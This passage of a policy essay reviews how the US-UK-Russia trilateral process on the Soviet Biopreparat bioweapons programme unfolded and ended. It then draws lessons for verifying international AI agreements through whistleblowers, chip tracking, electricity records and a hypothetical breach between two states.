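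Some American officials had no such doubts. Leitenberg quotes them telling the *Washington Post* in April 1994 that an offensive programme was still under way and that Yeltsin's decrees "have not filtered down to the working levels". They relied largely on two new defectors, who had left Russia in the winter of 1992 and the autumn of 1993.

### Pfizer and Evans Medical

The Russians made their return visits in February and March 1994. In the United States they chose the government's animal disease centre on Plum Island, New York, and two sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer, at Vigo in Indiana and Groton in Connecticut. Vigo had been a weapons plant at the end of the Second World War and was now derelict.

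Pfizer had 48 hours' notice of each visit. The company was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene personally before it would let the Russians in. Kelly thought the visits were uncomfortable but unlikely to have harmed Pfizer's business.

Evans Medical in Liverpool had a much easier time. The Russians suspected it of making anthrax, but it had packaged anthrax vaccine, made elsewhere, for British troops in the Gulf War. Advisers from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence helped the company with the visit, and it showed that it had never done forbidden work. Good preparation may explain the difference, though a comparison of two companies is weak evidence.

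From 1995 to 2001 the BWC's members negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections to the treaty. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Kelly writes that the "intensely negative reaction" of Pfizer, and later of the American drug industry's trade association, contributed to the rejection. He does not explain how a grievance from 1994 affected a decision seven years later, and American officials gave other reasons. In another chapter of the same yearbook, Jenni Rissanen quotes John Bolton, the under secretary for arms control, arguing that such agreements failed to confront the problem effectively. She also cites diplomats who said the United States had left some of its biodefence research out of its annual declarations, which would have given it another reason to oppose inspections. Pfizer's anger was probably one influence among several. But if Kelly is even partly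 right, the return visits that kept the process with Russia going also helped defeat a wider inspection system.

### How the process ended

The working group met in London in April 1994, where the Americans and British gave a confidential account of their former weapons programmes and the Russians gave nothing in return. The Russians gave a presentation at a second meeting in Moscow that autumn, but it fell far short of what the other two governments expected.

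The group also discussed the "Rules of the Road", a set of conditions for future visits that, according to Lloyd's answer in Hansard, were intended for military sites. They included a limit of two days per visit, a narrow definition of a site, and objectives that both sides had to agree beforehand. Even if the Russians had opened a military laboratory under these rules, they would have controlled much of what the visitors learned.

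Russia never opened a military site to visitors. At a summit in May 1995 it agreed in principle to allow visits that August, but Leitenberg reported in May 1996 that they had still not happened.

Kelly blames reciprocity for much of the trouble. The British and Americans wanted challenge inspections, which investigate a specific suspicion about the other side and are not naturally reciprocal. Return visits drew attention away from Russia and gave it a chance to make accusations of its own. It was also unclear whether Russia should receive as many visits as Britain and the United States combined, or as many as each of them. Any equal arrangement would eventually have broken down, because Russia had far more sites that needed explaining. Kelly thinks tougher negotiation might have avoided reciprocity, but he concedes that reciprocity kept the process going. The directors of secret institutes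 probably found it easier to admit foreign inspectors if Russians were going to inspect foreign sites too.

Western leaders were still raising the subject in 1994. Clinton raised it with Yeltsin in January and September, and his defence secretary raised it in Moscow in March. But by the middle of the decade it was competing with other problems in relations with Russia that looked easier to solve. The secrecy may have made it easier to neglect. A British defence minister refused to discuss Russia's programme because the three countries could exchange information only in confidence (Hansard, 1994), so members of Parliament had little they could use to press the government.

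Senior diplomats from the three countries met in London in October 1995 and only added to the list of disagreements. They also failed to resolve access to sites in other countries, including the other former Soviet republics. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher. Christopher did not reply, and the process ended.

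### Kelly's verdict and Leitenberg's

Kelly writes that the trilateral agreement "failed dramatically", yet he also calls it a significant achievement. The visits confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites and produced evidence that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty from 1975 to 1991. Russia destroyed or dismantled some facilities and equipment at Obolensk, and the sites at Berdsk and Omutninsk changed to other uses. Kelly is cautious about crediting the process with these changes, since some institutes turned to civilian work because they needed the money. He also says that the process encouraged Yeltsin's admission in 1992, but the admission came months before the Trilateral Statement, so only the 1991 visits could have encouraged it.

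Leitenberg is harsher about the people in charge, concluding that after six years of protests and promises, neither the Soviet nor the Russian leadership "was in any great hurry" to get rid of what remained of the programme. His judgement seems fair, even if Yeltsin was weak and his subordinates disobeyed him. Kelly observes that many of the directors who had run the illegal work were still in their jobs in 2002, and Russian leaders had had ten years to replace them.

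Kelly thought any new attempt should begin with the accused government giving a full account of its past work, preferably in writing, so that inspectors would have something to check. In Russia, inspectors had to find out what the programme had been while trying to establish whether it had stopped.

### Russian compliance today

American assessments of Russia have become firmer since the process ended. In April 1996 the Defense Department wrote only that Russia "may be retaining" the ability to produce biological weapons. By 2005 the State Department was accusing Russia of maintaining an offensive programme (Arms Control Today, 2005), and it repeated the charge in 2021 (NDU Press, 2023). The U.S. State Department's *2025 arms control treaty compliance report* (2025) concludes that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme and can now produce and use biological weapons. The problem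 inspectors had with closed military sites also remains.

The public evidence for this is indirect. Russia is renovating the military institute at Sergiyev Posad, formerly Zagorsk. It has criminalised disclosing information about the Soviet programme, and in its annual declarations on defensive research it reports "nothing new to declare". None of this proves that Russia is making weapons, and outsiders cannot check any secret evidence the Americans have. The United States imposed more sanctions over the issue in May 2024, but the two governments did not discuss it that year.

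Russia makes accusations of its own. Its Defence Ministry claimed in June 2026 that newly released American papers were further evidence of Ukrainian violations of the BWC, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The Russian International Affairs Council complains in *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* that five of NATO's 32 members failed to submit their voluntary reports under the treaty in 2026, including Germany, for the first time in 40 years.

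The United States still uses formal protests. In October 2026 it complained to Russia about the Russian response to the death of a worker from a plague research centre in Siberia (ABC News, *US issues formal complaint to Russia over response to suspected death*, 2026). Russia denied that there had been a laboratory accident. *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026) reported that the World Health Organization wanted to know what caused the woman's pneumonia and why the authorities had initially monitored nearly 200 of her contacts. The United States based its complaint on Russia's international health obligations, not on the BWC.

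BWC members can ask the UN Security Council to investigate a suspected breach, but Russia has a veto there, which Kelly expected it to use. On 7 December 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told a working group on strengthening the BWC that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

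## What the case suggests for verifying AI agreements

For people designing AI agreements, the obvious lesson of Biopreparat is the BWC's lack of inspections. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five sets of security agreements and examined how each had dealt with cheating. They conclude that a programme of more than 50,000 people went undetected under the BWC because the treaty had no means of verification and relied on states to report on themselves. They argue that AI agreements will need robust verification, which could include continuous monitoring and short-notice inspections.

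Their account moves from the defectors to this lesson without mentioning the protests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a long technical survey, mentions the treaty in one sentence of its arms control review, calling it "notoriously violated". Aaron Scher, who works on AI treaties at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, cites it more hopefully in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* He lists it among the precedents for banning a dangerous technology, though he warns that an AI treaty would not be routine.

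Inspectors alone would probably not have found Biopreparat. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that nuclear inspections designed around declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Biopreparat's institutes stood in plain view, and even the 1991 visitors, who knew what to look for, left without proof. Britain and the United States needed an insider to tell them what the sites were for, and then access to check. In their protests, they used the insider's testimony to demand that access. Wasil and colleagues do not make this argument, and applying it to AI takes some inference.

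### Insiders and their safety

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check how a state uses large numbers of AI chips. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and espionage. The technical methods still need a lot of development. Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that whistleblower programmes could be ready in less than a year.

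Large AI projects involve many potential informants. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But Biopreparat had tens of thousands of staff and ran for about fifteen years before Pasechnik defected. Fear, closed borders, cover stories and tight limits on who was told the real aim explain much of that silence.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors privately show employees what their employer has declared about their work. An engineer who knew nothing of a breach might still notice that the description was wrong. This would work less well if the employer had told its staff the same story it told the inspectors, as Biopreparat did.

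Some Biopreparat scientists also say that they had never heard of the treaty. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, proposes that leaders publicly declare secret AI work a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. He also proposes asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and cash rewards like those of the American securities regulator, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that people working on a secret project may also be motivated to report it by fear of what they are building.

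There may be fewer such people in future. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training automated engineers to report violations. A cheating state could remove that training, but it would need people to do so, and they might reveal what they had done.

The British and Americans could be specific with Moscow because Pasechnik was already safe in Britain. An engineer still working in a secret data centre would be in danger as soon as the accuser named the building. Baker and colleagues propose that all relevant employees make regular visits of equal length to an office the inspectors control, so that nobody stands out. This hides who is talking, but the other government may still identify the source if only twenty people know the information. The accuser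 would do better to use the engineer's report to guide its search, then confront the other government with satellite images or power records.

### Leaders who may not know

A protest to a head of government works best if he can find out the truth. Neither Gorbachev nor Yeltsin's diplomats could rely on what the people in charge of the programme told them. An AI company could likewise break an agreement without telling its own government. Scher considers both established companies and secret state projects as possible violators. Among other measures, he proposes that companies regularly submit statements, signed by perhaps five or more employees from different divisions, that no forbidden research is under way.

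Such statements would give a leader several independent answers to compare. A government that had ordered the breach could also order people to sign, but then more people would know about the breach. An accuser that is unsure what the leader knows should probably copy the British and American letter of August 1992, which allowed Yeltsin to act without confessing.

### Trade secrets and return visits

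A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators. A cluster of AI chips can likewise serve commercial products, intelligence analysis or a military programme. Daley places AI computing between biotechnology and missile silos, because a big cluster is at least a large industrial installation that uses a lot of power.

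His main worry is that better inspection may make states less willing to accept it. To show that it has kept to a limit, a company might have to reveal how many chips it has, how it connects them and how it organises its training. If its government restricts access for fear of spying, doubts remain, and opponents of the agreement can use them to demand still more access. AI makes this worse by helping inspectors draw conclusions from data that looked harmless when the company handed it over. Wasil and colleagues' account of the failed BWC inspection protocol shows the same difficulty. They say the United States rejected the protocol because it threatened commercial secrets and would still have let a cheat hide work at undeclared sites.

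Pfizer's reaction to its Russian visitors suggests that AI companies would resist inspections too, and they may have more to lose, since a rival could use a stolen model at once. Baker and colleagues want software to run the tests on secured machines and report little more than whether the company has complied. In the nuclear study, Baker is fairly optimistic that such methods would reduce the secrecy problem to one that nuclear states have already tolerated. But engineers still have to develop these methods and show that a hostile government cannot get around them.

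Reciprocity could be easier to arrange than it was with Russia. The United States and China both have large AI industries, so each would have reason to inspect the other's and protect its own. They could agree at the start on equal routine inspections and a separate right to investigate a particular suspicion, which Kelly's teams never had. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members that right, and the accused state cannot refuse an inspection, but Scher notes that no member has ever used it.

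### What inspectors could count

Biological weapons inspectors had no product to track that was comparable to the AI chip. A leading AI developer needs thousands of these specialised chips, and one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this concentration would let inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

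Finding the chips that already exist is harder. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers use as a standard unit of computing power. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single analysis, in which image-recognition software found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

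Research on algorithms leaves much less evidence. Scher cites a study of the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half were developed with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips. A finished model is also easy to copy, because it consists of files of numbers known as weights. Closing the data centre does not remove copies stored elsewhere. Daley writes that a system which catches a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

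Delay would therefore do more harm than it did in the Soviet case. About eight months passed between the démarche of May 1990 and the first site visits. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026). In the time it took to arrange the 1991 visits, a state could build a data centre, train a model for several months and move the weights. The visitors to Pokrov in 1993 could still tell from the hardened buildings what the plant had been for, but a data centre looks the same before and after a forbidden training run, so inspectors would need records that the machines made during the run.

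Baker and colleagues suggest that in extreme cases inspectors could demand that a suspected country shut down its declared AI computers while they investigate. A shutdown would be very expensive for an innocent country, but it would also give the accused an incentive Moscow never had to settle the terms of a visit quickly.

### A hypothetical breach

Suppose two states, A and B, agree that no training run may use more than 10²⁵ operations, a limit from one of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten review. Each must declare its chips. State A declares a site with 10,000 H100s and says the site only runs existing models for customers. An engineer there tells State B that the site has many more chips and is secretly training a model above the limit.

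State B obtains the site's electricity records, which show an average draw of 26 megawatts over 90 days. It can now apply a version of the excess-capacity test that the three governments planned for biological sites in 1992:

undeclared chips = (measured power ÷ power per chip) − declared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten put 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, or 1 kilowatt per chip. Scher and Thiergart put 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 26 megawatts would supply 20,000 chips, which is 10,000 more than State A declared. At 1 kilowatt per chip, it would supply 26,000, or 16,000 more than declared.

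Baker and colleagues' figures imply that an H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half its theoretical peak. Ten thousand undeclared chips could therefore reach the limit in just under twelve days.

This supports the engineer's story but doesn't prove it. The extra power might be going to inefficient cooling or to other machines in the building. If the chips are there, they might be serving customers, which is what State A said its other chips were doing. The records also can't show who ordered the work, whether A's leader knew, or where the weights are now. A normal electricity bill wouldn't have cleared State A either, because it could have run the forbidden training on its declared chips or used its own generator.

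State B also depends on A's electricity company for the records, and asking about a single site could expose the engineer. It would be safer to ask for the records of a dozen sites at once. If the figures still looked wrong, the next step would be a visit to count the chips.

A smaller breach would be much harder to confirm, and State B might have only the engineer's word as evidence. A separate site with 1,000 H100s would draw about 1 megawatt, well below the level at which satellite detection is reliable, and could reach the same limit in about 116 days.

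If the agreement banned undeclared chips as well as oversized training runs, State B would only have to show that the extra chips existed to prove a breach. Baker and colleagues similarly note that, under a cap on the computing power a state may own, inspectors need to look for hidden clusters but don't need to know what the declared ones are used for. The BWC had no such rule, so spare capacity at a Soviet plant was suspicious but not in itself a breach.

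### Objections to the comparison

Biopreparat is a single case, and we know about it because somebody exposed it. We don't know how many secret programmes never produced a defector, so we can't tell from this case how far to rely on insiders. Nuclear arms control provides more cases. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear inspection systems, but those systems faced only a few serious attempts at cheating.

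The Soviet Union was also collapsing. Gorbachev needed Western goodwill, and Yeltsin could blame the programme on a government that no longer existed. Neither the United States nor China is in that position today. A secure leader would find it easier to close a secret programme than Gorbachev did, but would have less reason to answer a foreign complaint.

Britain and the United States were also allies that had already given up biological weapons. They shared their evidence and delivered one message, and they had no competing programme that would benefit from a Soviet shutdown. If the United States accused China of breaking an AI agreement, or China accused the United States, the accused country could dismiss the complaint as its main competitor's attempt to slow it down. Finke assumes an agreement between China and the members of NATO. Several NATO members could then protest together, but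 China would have no ally in the agreement to confirm its accusations.

NIPP, an American defence policy institute, rejects the arms control model for AI altogether. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, unsuited to an approach that counts and caps weapons, and that China would gain from slowing everyone else while it catches up. The argument about counting goes too far, since chips are harder to hide than ideas and inspectors could count many of them. But a state that limited its AI development would give up much more than the Soviet Union would have by closing Biopreparat. Daley concedes that a country expecting a lasting advantage from being first might not accept even a duty to give warning of large training runs.

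### Where the United States and China stand

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House said that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Beijing did not immediately comment, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had agreed on a new name for AI, "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also began a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

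Xi again called for cooperation on AI before he met Trump in Shenzhen that month, as Stan (2026) reported in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*. But Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, whereas Xi said during the September visit that the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*.

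Neither government has announced a binding limit on AI development. The incident channel might one day carry a private complaint like the one ambassadors Braithwaite and Matlock delivered in May 1990, but they had a treaty to cite.
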